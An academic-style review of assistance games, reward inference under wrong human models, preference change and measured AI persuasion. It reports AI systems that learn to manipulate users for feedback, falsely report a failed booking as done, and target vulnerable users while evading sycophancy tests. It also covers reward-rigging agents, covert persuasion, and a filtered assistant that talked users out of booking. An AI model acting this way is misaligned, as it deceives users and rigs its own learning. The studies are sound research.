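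## Simulations and user studies with a wrong model of the person

Any model of a person is likely to be wrong somewhere, so designers need to know how much a wrong model hurts a robot's performance. Researchers have mostly studied this in simulation. They write a program to play the person, give it a known reward and a known bias, and let a robot infer the reward under a different assumption about how the person behaves. Because they chose the reward, they can measure exactly how much of it the robot loses. But simulated people err only as programmed, so these tests can show how sensitive a robot is to a given error but not which errors real people will make. Studies with real participants come closer to showing that, though researchers know the true reward only if they assign it, for example by paying people for points.

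### Features the robot doesn't know about

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compared a robot that always follows orders with one that tries to work out what the person wants. In each round, a simulated, noisily rational person orders one of ten actions. Each action has ten features, and the person's preferences, θ, give each feature a weight. The second robot estimates these weights from all the orders so far and takes whichever action looks best.

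If this robot's model is right, its best policy never does worse on average than obeying, and it does better whenever the person makes mistakes. The robot can recognise a mistaken order by comparing it with the person's many other orders. The more mistakes the person makes, the more the robot eventually gains over obeying, although it also learns more slowly.

This advantage can disappear when the robot's list of features is too short. Suppose Alice is choosing among three hotels. The first is the cheapest and most central, the third is the most expensive and most remote, and the second is halfway between them in both price and location. She orders the second because it is quiet, but the robot considers only price and location. No weights on those two features make the second hotel better than both of the others, so the robot treats her order as a mistake and books one of the others. In the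 simulations, robots with missing features disobeyed more than they should have, and could do worse than a robot that simply obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features were more obedient and eventually gained the full advantage.

A wrong value for the person's rationality does not affect the choices of a robot that uses the weights that make the person's orders most probable, because the error multiplies all the weights by the same number. It can change the choices of the theoretically best robot, which also takes its prior into account.

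Milli and colleagues also found a way to detect missing features. If a robot has the right features and chooses the most probable weights based on a single order, it should agree with almost any order. So it can obey the first ten orders while checking whether it would have agreed with each one. Frequent disagreement suggests that features are missing, and the robot should then keep obeying. This improved results when features were missing and did no lasting harm otherwise, but the simulated person matched the robot's model in every other respect.

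Another remedy is to ask the person about the missing feature. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), twelve participants gave a robot demonstrations, and they became less careful about other features when asked to focus on one the robot didn't understand. A robot that took such a demonstration as a complete statement of what they wanted would correct its error about that feature but introduce a new one about the others.

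### Assuming the wrong bias

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with eight biases, including short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. They scored a robot by the probability it assigned to the true reward after watching one of these people. A robot that wrongly assumed the person was noisily rational could score worse than one that ignored the person's behaviour and kept its prior.

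In one of their examples, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because they don't look far enough ahead to notice a larger one. The robot assumes they have seen both, and concludes that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the large one.

However, if the robot knows about the bias, the same short-sightedness can help it infer the person's reward. In a driving simulation, a driver had one of four possible rewards, and the robot knew how many steps ahead the driver planned. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whatever their reward. The robot's log loss, which is lower when it gives the true reward more probability, was 1.383, almost the same as for guessing among four options (1.386). Drivers who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and merged if they didn't. The loss was then 0.690,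 about what the robot would get by narrowing the four possible rewards to two.

In small random environments, seven of the eight biases could make a person's behaviour more informative than perfectly rational behaviour at some strengths, but at many others the robot learned less. The robot also had to know which bias the person had, but in many cases it didn't need to know the bias's strength to make much better inferences than it would by assuming noisy rationality.

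Chan and colleagues say they didn't test real people because researchers can't assign someone a bias. They also wouldn't know the person's true reward, so they couldn't check the robot's answer.

### Learning the bias from data

A robot could try to learn a person's biases instead of guessing them. The no-free-lunch theorem rules this out without further assumptions, so Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the robot knows the person's reward in some tasks, or that the person is close to optimal.

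They tested a neural network on twelve kinds of simulated people moving around small grids. For each one, the network inferred a reward, and they measured how much of the maximum possible reward a robot would earn by planning with it:

| Model of the person | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| Noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Learned, with the reward known in 7,000 of 8,000 tasks | 89.5% |
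| Learned, starting from a near-optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learned, without that starting point | 2.6% |

Learning the bias was better than assuming the wrong one, but it failed almost completely without an assumption to start from.

Shah and colleagues were still disappointed. When the person was perfectly rational, an exact planning algorithm reached 98.1%, compared with about 87% for the learned models. They concluded that approximating planning with a neural network hurt performance more than learning the bias helped. Their detailed results are more favourable to learning than this suggests, because exact planning helped most when the assumption about the person was nearly right. The exact algorithm fell to 8.7% when the otherwise rational person's choices were noisy, and it averaged 71.9% over all twelve kinds of people, below both of the successful learned models.

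### Why the theorems and the experiments disagree

Skalse and Abate proved that a tiny error in the model of a person can make the inferred reward badly wrong. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved a similar result in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, but argued that it should rarely matter.

Their negative theorem covers tasks with a continuous range of actions. For any model and any set of observations, there is a possible person whose behaviour is almost identical to the model's but whose reward is very far from the one the robot infers. The proof constructs this person by changing the model's behaviour only at the actions the robot observed. There is no reason to expect real people's biases to be concentrated on those actions.

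The positive theorem bounds the average error:

E‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · E[D]

θ̂ is the inferred reward parameter and θ* is the true one. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly the model predicts the person's actions and is zero for a perfect model. The constant c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity, which roughly requires behaviour to respond to the reward in a consistent direction, so that someone who prefers chocolate never switches to vanilla because chocolate gets better. If the condition holds, halving D halves the bound on the error.

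A proportional bound can still be loose. Hong and colleagues give a formula for D when the discount factor is wrong. With two actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.91, the formula allows D to be as high as 4.4. A model could stay within that limit while giving 99.99% probability to an option the person chooses half the time.

Their experiments turned out much better than this. In simulations of people who were short-sighted, misjudged how the world works or were still learning a task, small modelling errors led to small errors in the inferred reward. They also had ten people play a lunar lander game, and the players often crashed because they didn't allow for gravity. They trained a program to imitate the pooled play and treated it as the true human. As they gradually changed the robot's model from a near-perfect pilot into this imitation, the robot's estimate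 of where the player was trying to land improved steadily. This is encouraging, but the "human" was an average of ten players, and the robot had to infer only one number.

The two sets of results on discount factors seem to contradict each other, because Hong and colleagues prove that the damage is proportional and Skalse and Abate prove that it need not be. Part of the explanation is that they measure damage differently. Hong and colleagues use the distance between parameters. By that measure, the robot's error in the earlier loan example was only about 1%, but it was enough to reverse the right decision. Skalse and Abate object to this measure because two rewards can be very close and still rank every policy in opposite orders.

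Skalse and Abate also allow almost any reward function, whereas Hong and colleagues assume that a single one fits the data best. Skalse and Abate say that this assumption fails in most real cases and that nobody has shown log-concavity to be typical. Hong and colleagues acknowledge both limitations and warn that a small error in the inferred reward can cause a large loss if the robot later acts in an environment that magnifies the error.

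The experiments are probably a better guide than the theorems for a narrow task with a few unknown numbers. An assistant that has to work out what someone wants from life is in a situation much closer to the one the theorems describe.

### How real people teach and correct robots

In the best pair of policies for an assistance game, the human acts partly to teach the robot. Milli and Dragan (2019) asked in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* what happens if the robot is wrong about whether the human is teaching.

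Suppose a robot thinks there is a 50% chance that walking on the grass is allowed, and it sees Alice take the pavement. If the grass is allowed and she isn't teaching, she takes the pavement half the time, so the robot should lower the chance to a third. If she is teaching, she would have walked on the grass to show that it is allowed, so the robot should conclude that it is forbidden. The robot therefore infers too much from her choice if it wrongly assumes she is teaching, and too little if it wrongly assumes she isn't.

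Milli and Dragan proved that, in any game with a common payoff, expecting teaching from a person who isn't teaching is at least as bad as not expecting it from a person who is. They then tested both kinds of robot on data from 60 people who moved through grids with safe and dangerous tiles, some of whom knew that a learner would watch them. The robot that expected teaching did worse with people who weren't teaching than the other robot did with people who were. More surprisingly, it had no advantage even with the people who were trying to teach. Its model of teaching came from cognitive science and fitted the data fairly well, but people seemed to differ in how much they taught. Estimating this for each person made the model's predictions more accurate but didn't improve the robot's guesses about the reward.

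Real corrections also differ from the usual models. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot arm and took control when they thought it was failing or making too little progress. They tended to step in after progress had stalled for a while, whereas simulated supervisors often react to a single bad action. Their corrections were also far from ideal, leaving the robot on average 3.16 times as many steps from finishing as the best action would have, compared with 1.91 times for ordinary demonstrations. A robot would therefore be wrong to assume that each intervention is a response to its latest action, or that each correction is the right thing to do.

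The choice of simulated person changed which learning methods looked best. Teegavarapu and colleagues ranked six methods with four real participants. A simulation in which the person steps in when progress stalls gave the same ranking, but the usual simulation did not. The new model was still poor at predicting when any one person would step in, since only 17.5% of the interventions it predicted in held-out data actually happened.

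Ratings vary from person to person. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) reports a study in which eight people rated a machine's behaviour. Some used four rating levels and others used twelve. Unlike simulated raters, the participants often gave different ratings to attempts that had earned similar rewards.

### Language models as simulated people

Many researchers now use language models to simulate people. This means they don't have to specify human biases by hand, but a model that has only been told to act like a person has its own biases. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) describes such models as more consistent and rational than people. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025), two older OpenAI models took fewer risks in lottery games than the people they were simulating.

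In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. They trained small chat assistants by reinforcement learning with different simulated users. Each simulated user had a goal that the assistant couldn't see, much like θ in an assistance game. One simulator was a language model told to play a user. Another was the same model after further training on messages real users had sent to chatbots. Then 283 people used the resulting assistants for writing tasks and chose between their answers.

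Training with the role-playing simulator raised the assistant's score with that simulator from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. People preferred the trained assistant to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance, so it had apparently learned to do well with the simulator but not with people. They preferred the assistant trained with the simulator based on real messages 58.1% of the time. On a separate benchmark, using a larger language model improved only the simulator based on real messages.

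This result supports Shah and colleagues' idea of learning a model of people from data, and shows that the approach can now help real users. But the study measured which answers users preferred, and those choices can be as unstable as any others, so it doesn't show that the assistant found out what users wanted.

Simulated users can also seem accurate on average while misrepresenting particular groups. In *SimulatorArena* (2025), simulators with detailed user profiles had a rank correlation of 0.7 with human judgements of assistants. But *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with real participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and found the simulations least accurate for speakers of African American and Indian English. Using a different language model to play the customer changed an assistant's success rate by up to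 nine percentage points.

A model of the user that fits past behaviour can still become wrong when the assistant changes. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), an assistant learned from simulated users when to ask questions, and some of what it learned carried over to real people. But the participants answered fewer of the trained assistant's questions, an effect that the simulation's model of impatience was not designed to capture. They may have stopped answering once they felt they had told the assistant enough.

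## Formal models of preferences that change

An assistance game fixes the human's preferences, θ, before the first move, and nothing the robot does afterwards can alter them. But people acquire and lose tastes, and sometimes they want something because a machine kept showing it to them. A robot that assumes θ is fixed has to explain the resulting changes in behavior by something other than a change in preferences.

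### One reward for before and after

Suppose a robot knows that Alice would refuse heroin if asked today, but would say she wanted it if the robot forced the drug on her before asking. The standard game assumes that Alice knows her reward and that her answers reflect it, so a single reward has to account for both answers. Under such a reward, heroin is bad for her if the robot asks first and good for her once she is addicted. A robot that accepts this reward will compare the two futures, and may well find a craving easier to satisfy than everything Alice cares about now.

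The robot can reach this conclusion just by predicting what she would say, without drugging anyone, because its beliefs about her reward must fit all the behaviour it expects from her.

*Biased reward-learning in CIRL* formalizes the problem with an example in which the robot's first action either manipulates the human or doesn't. The human then pursues one reward if not manipulated and another if manipulated. In the 2016 definition of CIRL, a reward depends only on the current state and actions, so no θ describes this human. If rewards can depend on the whole history, a compound reward fits, equal to the first reward if there was no manipulation and the second if there was. Formally, the robot is then learning a fact about θ, even though its first action determines which reward the human pursues.

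The robot's choice also depends on how the rewards in the two futures are scaled relative to each other, which Alice's behaviour can't reveal. Suppose the robot expects a reward of 10 if it doesn't manipulate Alice and 100 if it does. Dividing the second reward by 1,000 wouldn't change what Alice does in either future, but the robot would then expect only 0.1 from manipulating her and would leave her alone. The robot therefore has to rely on its prior to determine the right scale.

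Alice could tell the robot in advance never to give her heroin, but she would have to foresee each kind of manipulation, and the robot would still need to know which of her answers to trust.

A fixed reward can represent some changes in what a person wants. Alice wants food when she is hungry and not when she is full, and a robot can treat her hunger as part of the state of the world. Problems arise when it is unclear whether Alice's later wishes should count.

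A robot can also affect what it learns through the options it offers. Suppose Alice picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. When offered all three, she picks A a sixth of the time, B a third of the time, and C half the time. The robot assigns equal probability to two reward functions. A is worth 0 under both. B is worth 10 and C is worth 5 under the first, and these two values are swapped under the second. Showing all three options carries a penalty of 1.

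The robot assumes that Alice will pick the best option available, so it expects 10 from showing her only B and C, and 9 from showing her all three options. It shows her B and C, she picks B, and it concludes that the first reward is correct. If it had shown her all three, she would most likely have picked C, which is evidence for the second reward. Because the robot observes only one choice, it also never sees her pick A over B, which neither reward can explain, and so she appears consistent.

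### Agents that rig their own learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, worked out when an agent can steer what it learns about its own reward. Their main example is a child who asks one parent for career advice and adopts whatever goal the parent names. Banking is the easier career, so it yields a reward of 10, while medicine yields 1. What the child can get away with depends on the parents:

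- **The parents agree, but the child doesn't know on what.** Asking either parent reveals a fact that was already settled. The learning process is "uninfluenceable".
- **The mother will say banker, the father will say doctor, and the child knows this.** The child asks the mother and collects 10. The process is "riggable", because the child is choosing its own goal.
- **Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other.** The chance of banking is one half whichever parent the child asks, so the process is "unriggable". But if the parents happen to disagree, the child's choice of parent still decides the career.

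An agent may even accept a lower score to rig the result. Suppose that asking the mother lowers the child's score by 1, whichever career follows. Asking the father is then better by a banker's standards (10 against 9) and by a doctor's (1 against 0). The child asks the mother anyway, because it expects to score 9 with her answer and 1 with his.

An agent can manipulate its reward even when it can't shift the odds of which reward it gets. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two rewards, so that it is rewarded when the other side wins. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. The agent still makes the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

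A standard assistance game is uninfluenceable because θ is fixed before play begins. Whatever the robot does, the beliefs it expects to hold later average to the beliefs it holds now. This answers the objection that such a robot would deliberately fool itself, but it doesn't help in the heroin case, where the robot's beliefs are coherent and giving the drug maximizes the compound reward.

### The dynamic-reward model

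Russell has long regarded preference change as an unsolved problem for assistance games. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he lists the "plasticity of human preferences" among the important open problems and divides it in two. The philosophical problem is how to decide on behalf of someone whose preferences change. The practical one is how to ensure that AI systems have no incentive to make people's preferences easier to satisfy by changing them.

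Russell and Anca Dragan, both authors of the 2016 paper, took up the two problems with Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Their dynamic-reward model, or DR-MDP, has these parts:

- S and A, the possible states of the world and the AI's possible actions.
- Θ, the cognitive states the person could be in. Each θ covers anything that affects the person's evaluations, including beliefs and moods as well as preferences.
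- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), a transition rule that gives the probability of the next state of the world and the next cognitive state together.
- R_θ(s, a, s′), a separate reward function for each θ.

The AI's actions can now change θ. Any step can also be evaluated under any θ, including steps the person lives through in a different cognitive state. For example, Alice asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, and later she tells it to ignore that and order a burger. Both her earlier and her later preferences apply to the burger.

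A policy is optimal for a given θ if it earns the most total reward when every step is scored using that θ. A situation is **normatively ambiguous** if no policy is optimal for every θ the person could reach. Carroll and colleagues assume that the AI knows all the reward functions and how they change, so better inference wouldn't remove the ambiguity.

They say an AI influences someone if its policy makes the likely course of θ over time different from what it would have been if the AI had done nothing. An objective creates an **influence incentive** if every optimal policy for it influences the person in this sense. The definition covers side effects as well as deliberate manipulation. It also requires a clear idea of inaction, which is often missing. For a social media feed, inaction might mean posts in chronological order, random posts or no feed at all.

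### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy content, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. The two Bobs judge these actions very differently:

| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Converted Bob | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob never wants to see this content, even if he becomes a believer, whereas converted Bob always wants to see it. No policy suits both, so the situation is normatively ambiguous.

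An obvious objective is the sum of Bob's rewards, each judged by the preferences he has at the time. The first exposure gets a reward of -100 because natural Bob judges it, and each later one gets 100 because converted Bob judges it. Over two steps, converting him yields 0 and leaving him alone yields 20. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30, and over ten they are 800 and 100. An AI that plans three or more steps ahead therefore converts him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning have roughly this objective, since they count each click as the user makes it.

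Someone who favors adding up momentary rewards could reply that if the numbers are right, Bob really is better off converted. But this conclusion requires the two Bobs' scores to be on the same scale, and nothing in the way people report rewards ensures that. Natural Bob could try to protect himself by reporting −10,000 instead of −100, but converted Bob could then raise his own figures, and the two could keep escalating indefinitely.

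A second example makes the objective look worse. Suppose a person's original self gives inaction 5 and influence 0, while the influenced self gives inaction 25 and influence 20. Over ten steps, inaction throughout scores 50, but influencing the person for nine steps and then doing nothing scores 185, because the influenced self gives higher scores. The AI therefore influences the person, even though both selves prefer inaction by the same margin.

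### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose judgement counts:

| Objective | Who judges the AI's actions | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's self at each step | Favours turning people into selves that give higher scores, as with Bob |
| Final reward | The last self judges everything | Converts Bob even when there is only one step |
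| Initial reward | The first self judges everything | Can lock people into their early views, or make them miserable for the sake of an old ambition |
| Natural shifts reward | The selves the person would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences, and can still cause unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The self at each step, but the AI may not alter how the selves develop | Often leaves inaction as the only option |
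| Myopic reward | The current self, looking one step ahead | Serves clickbait, keeps a converted Bob converted, and makes the AI less capable |
| Privileged reward | One self that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick it, and the AI may still push the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | All reachable selves, each of which must find the policy at least as good as inaction | Often leaves inaction as the only option |

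The standard assistance game fits the third or seventh row. If θ describes Alice's preferences at the start of play, the robot keeps serving those preferences even after hers change. If θ describes what she would want overall, someone has to specify what she would want overall.

An AI that serves a person's initial reward can have a reason to change that person. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it doesn't make him happy. He won't pursue this on his own, but his AI assistant could motivate him. Once he is a poet, he hates it. An AI that serves his initial reward pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, changing his preferences as a side effect. By his own later judgement, he loses 10 units of reward per step.

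ParetoUD, short for Pareto-efficient and unambiguously desirable, is the paper's own suggestion. Among the policies that every self finds at least as good as inaction, it selects those that can't be improved for one self without making things worse for another. This allows some useful influence. Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and all three possible Taylors agree that staying stuck is worst, so the AI may encourage either career. Bob's natural self finds any exposure worse than inaction, so in his case the AI does nothing.

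These examples are tiny and their numbers are invented. They prove that each of the eight objectives can fail, which is all that Carroll and colleagues use them to show, but they don't show how often real systems would fail in these ways. They also don't rule out that some other objective could succeed.

There is also a limit to what any objective could achieve from rewards alone. Diana is lying on the couch, tired, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she hates when tired but welcomes once she has some energy. Her payoffs are identical to Bob's. Many people would approve of nudging Diana and disapprove of converting Bob, but an objective based only on states, actions and rewards must treat the two cases alike. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description might distinguish them, but doubt that designers could collect everything relevant from people.

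### Planning further ahead

With Bob, the AI's decision depended on how many steps it considered. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for cases with two reward functions, predictable transitions and a change that can't be undone. If the person's average real-time reward could be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, then over a long enough horizon every policy that maximises real-time reward causes the change.

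The proof works because the price of changing someone is a one-off, while the gain recurs at every step. Suppose the switch costs 110 compared with inaction, as Bob's does, but then earns only one extra point per step. An AI that plans 100 steps ahead leaves the person alone, and one that plans 200 steps ahead doesn't. (Bob's own case falls outside the theorem because he recovers if the AI stops.)

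Short horizons are not always safer, because some influence brings immediate reward. Clickbait gets a click now but reduces the user's trust later, so an AI that looks one step ahead serves it, while one that looks further ahead may not. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. But a longer horizon could make it worthwhile for the AI to build up an addictive habit in the user. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence people.

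### Putting θ into the state

Defenders of the standard model might reply that it can already represent changing preferences. The designer can treat θ as part of the state, like hunger, and write a single fixed reward that depends on it.

The reply is mathematically correct. Carroll and colleagues prove that any objective defined over a whole course of events has the same optimal policies as some ordinary decision problem with a fixed reward. Their construction stores the full history in the state and gives the entire reward at the end.

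But the designer has to choose the objective before the construction can start. The obvious choice for Bob is a reward of −100 for showing him the content while he is in his natural state and 100 for showing it while he is converted. This is the same as real-time reward, and maximising it converts him. To protect natural Bob, the designer has to write a different function, in which natural Bob's judgement outweighs converted Bob's. The compound reward in the heroin case worked the same way and also left this choice to the designer.

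So the fixed-reward formalism can still be used, but only if someone decides which self counts. This is Russell's philosophical problem, and the model of the game can't solve it. According to *Are Humans ‘Human Compatible’?*, Russell asks in his 2019 book whether it would ever make sense for someone who prefers A to choose to prefer B instead. Sometimes it plainly would, since people take up running in the hope of learning to like it. Someone who feels sick at the thought of strawberries might later be glad that an assistant talked them into trying some. Most people would accept that but reject the heroin case, and they would also object to a robot that shielded them from every new taste. But in both the strawberry and heroin cases the person ends up approving of the change, so a rule based on later approval can't separate them.

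The dynamic-reward model has trouble with this too. Its reward functions score what happens in the world, so the model represents a person's wish to change, or not to change, only indirectly. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting people directly evaluate changes to their preferences.

### Limits on how an AI may change people

The latest proposal, Kanwal and Tran's *Constructive Alignment* (2026), centres on limits of this kind. They argue that AI systems can't avoid shaping preferences, so designers should govern how they do it. They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. Their model keeps θ in the state and adds the person's beliefs about the world and the way the system presents information and choices. Designers and institutions control that presentation, so the model can separate the effects of an interface from those of the AI's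 own decisions.

The AI tries to improve its best estimate of the person's well-being over time, subject to five constraints:

1. **Inner coherence.** It must not create too much conflict between the layers, for example by helping someone earn more for their family in a way that leaves no time for the family.
2. **Reflective endorsement.** The person, looking back at the end, must not regret too much of what happened.
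3. **Bounded influence.** Preferences may move only so far, and only so fast, from where they would have gone under some baseline policy.
4. **Epistemic integrity.** The AI must not be expected to increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape the person's preferences.
5. **Empowerment under uncertainty.** The less sure the AI is about what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

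In the earlier examples, reflective endorsement would stop an AI from pushing Derek into poetry, because he ends up regretting it. It wouldn't protect Bob, who has no regrets after his conversion. Epistemic integrity would protect Bob if the conspiracy theories are false, and it would still allow Diana's exercise. Adding beliefs to the model therefore separates Bob's case from Diana's, though the two look identical in terms of reward. This can't help when someone's values change without any factual mistake. Bounded influence still applies there, but it limits good changes as strictly as bad ones.

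Kanwal and Tran criticise ParetoUD because it is likely to recommend inaction in most real situations. They avoid this in their own constraints by allowing some influence, but leave open how to measure conflict, regret and influence, how much of each to tolerate, and which baseline to use. They suggest a human tutor as a possible baseline for a teaching system. They also concede that using no intervention as the baseline is inadequate when a person's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination, which philosophers discuss as the problem of adaptive preferences.

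## Measured effects of AI systems on what people want and believe

Experiments with existing AI systems give some idea of how much these systems change real people, which the stories of Bob and Derek can't show. None of these systems plays an assistance game, so the experiments test the game's assumptions about people but not its algorithm.

A change in someone's stated opinion breaks the assumption of a fixed reward only if it reflects a change in what the person wants. Suppose an assistant talks Alice into supporting a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. She may now believe the policy would cost less than she thought, in which case she still wants the same things and θ hasn't changed. She may have changed only her survey answer. Or she may care more about equality than she used to, which would break the assumption. Very few experiments can distinguish these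 three cases.

### Political attitudes after one conversation

The largest experiments measure stated attitudes. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 UK adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with a statement out of 100 before and after the conversation. Conversations lasted about nine minutes and moved participants an average of 9.4 points towards the model's side, compared with a control group. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.5 if they initially disagreed.

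Some of the models had extra training to make them more persuasive. In one method, a second model predicted which of at least 12 replies would change the person's mind most, and the chatbot sent that one. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a much larger commercial model. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point.

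Giving people a lot of information was the most persuasive strategy. Each additional factual claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion, which suggests that participants were largely changing their beliefs about the policies. Such changes are compatible with a fixed reward. But the most persuasive models and instructions also tended to produce the least accurate claims. If Alice supports a policy because of a false claim about its cost, a robot that treats her new attitude as evidence of her values will infer the wrong θ, even though θ never changed.

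Unlike random error, a shift of this kind goes in the direction the model was arguing for, so averaging more answers won't remove it.

Much of the persuasive effect of talking to an AI system fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again a month after they had talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained. A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), found AI systems more persuasive than every group of human persuaders it tested, including champion debaters and professional canvassers. When 2,782 participants rated their attitudes again five to ten months later, the effect of the AI conversations had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

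The same project supports the idea that AI persuades people mostly through the information it gives them. When the researchers limited an AI to the debaters' typing speed and message length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and persuaded no better than debaters who had practised against the AI.

### Persuasion in ordinary use

Researchers paid these participants to discuss politics with a chatbot, which few people do of their own accord. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied people using an assistant for their own purposes. They built a general-purpose chatbot, which 3,160 American voters used for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever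 the subject came up naturally.

This moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 0.05 points on a five-point scale. Other participants used an unmodified chatbot for the eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation. That conversation moved their attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

Part of the reason is that the chatbot rarely had an opening to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned, even though Velez and colleagues added features halfway through to encourage talk about the economy. But even for people who received an argument because of the instructions, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. A passing mention is probably much weaker than a sustained argument, and its effect may also wear off quickly. Among people who had an opening for the topic in the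 day before the final survey, the effect was 0.099, although this comparison wasn't randomised. The weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect built up over time.

Users of the modified chatbot were also slightly more likely to say that it was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it.

This supports the fixed-reward assumption, at least for the kind of gradual drift that an everyday assistant might cause. However, the finding covers only one issue, and the chatbot was deliberately restrained and had no training in persuasion. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid the same users to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably. Their attitudes shifted by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

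### What people write, buy and give

A writing assistant can influence users' opinions on a topic they have already chosen to write about. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* by Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that favoured one side, which affected both the opinions in their posts and the attitudes they reported in a survey afterwards.

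*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible explanation. Participants accepted only suggestions they agreed with, but the assistant determined which ideas they saw. That would fit Slovic's thesis about constructed preferences, though the study wasn't designed to establish causation.

Choices with something at stake are better evidence than survey answers. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 frequent readers choose an e-book to receive. They had picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored", so these were no better suited to the readers than the rest.

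| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting sponsored books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

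The persuasive chatbot led at least 39% of people to choose differently than they would have with the search engine. A robot that treated those choices as evidence of a fixed taste in books would mostly be learning about the effects of the chatbot's persuasion.

Whether anyone's taste changed is less clear. Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant differences between the groups. When participants learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion groups. Most people probably had no strong preference among books they hadn't read, so the chatbot could determine which one they chose without changing what they enjoy.

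AI also had a strong initial influence on giving. Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate some of it to Save the Children. Talking to an AI that asked for donations raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

Changes in attitude are also a poor guide to changes in action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), the versions of the AI that shifted attitudes most didn't get the most people to sign a petition. Across eight persuasion strategies, the correlation between the two effects was 0.18, which could easily be due to chance. So the large shifts in survey answers don't show that people's behaviour, which the robot uses as evidence in an assistance game, would shift by a similar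 amount.

### Systems that learn to influence their users

In most of these experiments, the model was told to persuade. The theory of influence incentives predicts that a system could learn to do so without being told. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in simulation in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained small language models to earn a thumbs-up from users played by another language model.

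Within a few rounds of training, the models learned to encourage drug use in users who wanted to hear that it was fine. A booking assistant learned to say that a failed booking had gone through. Even when only 2% of the simulated users would reward harmful advice, the models learned to recognise those users and gave harmful advice only to them. Standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) mostly failed to detect the problem.

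Two remedies had mixed results. Adding safety examples to the training data had little effect, even when they made up three quarters of it. Filtering out harmful conversations often helped, but it led the booking assistant to talk users out of booking at all.

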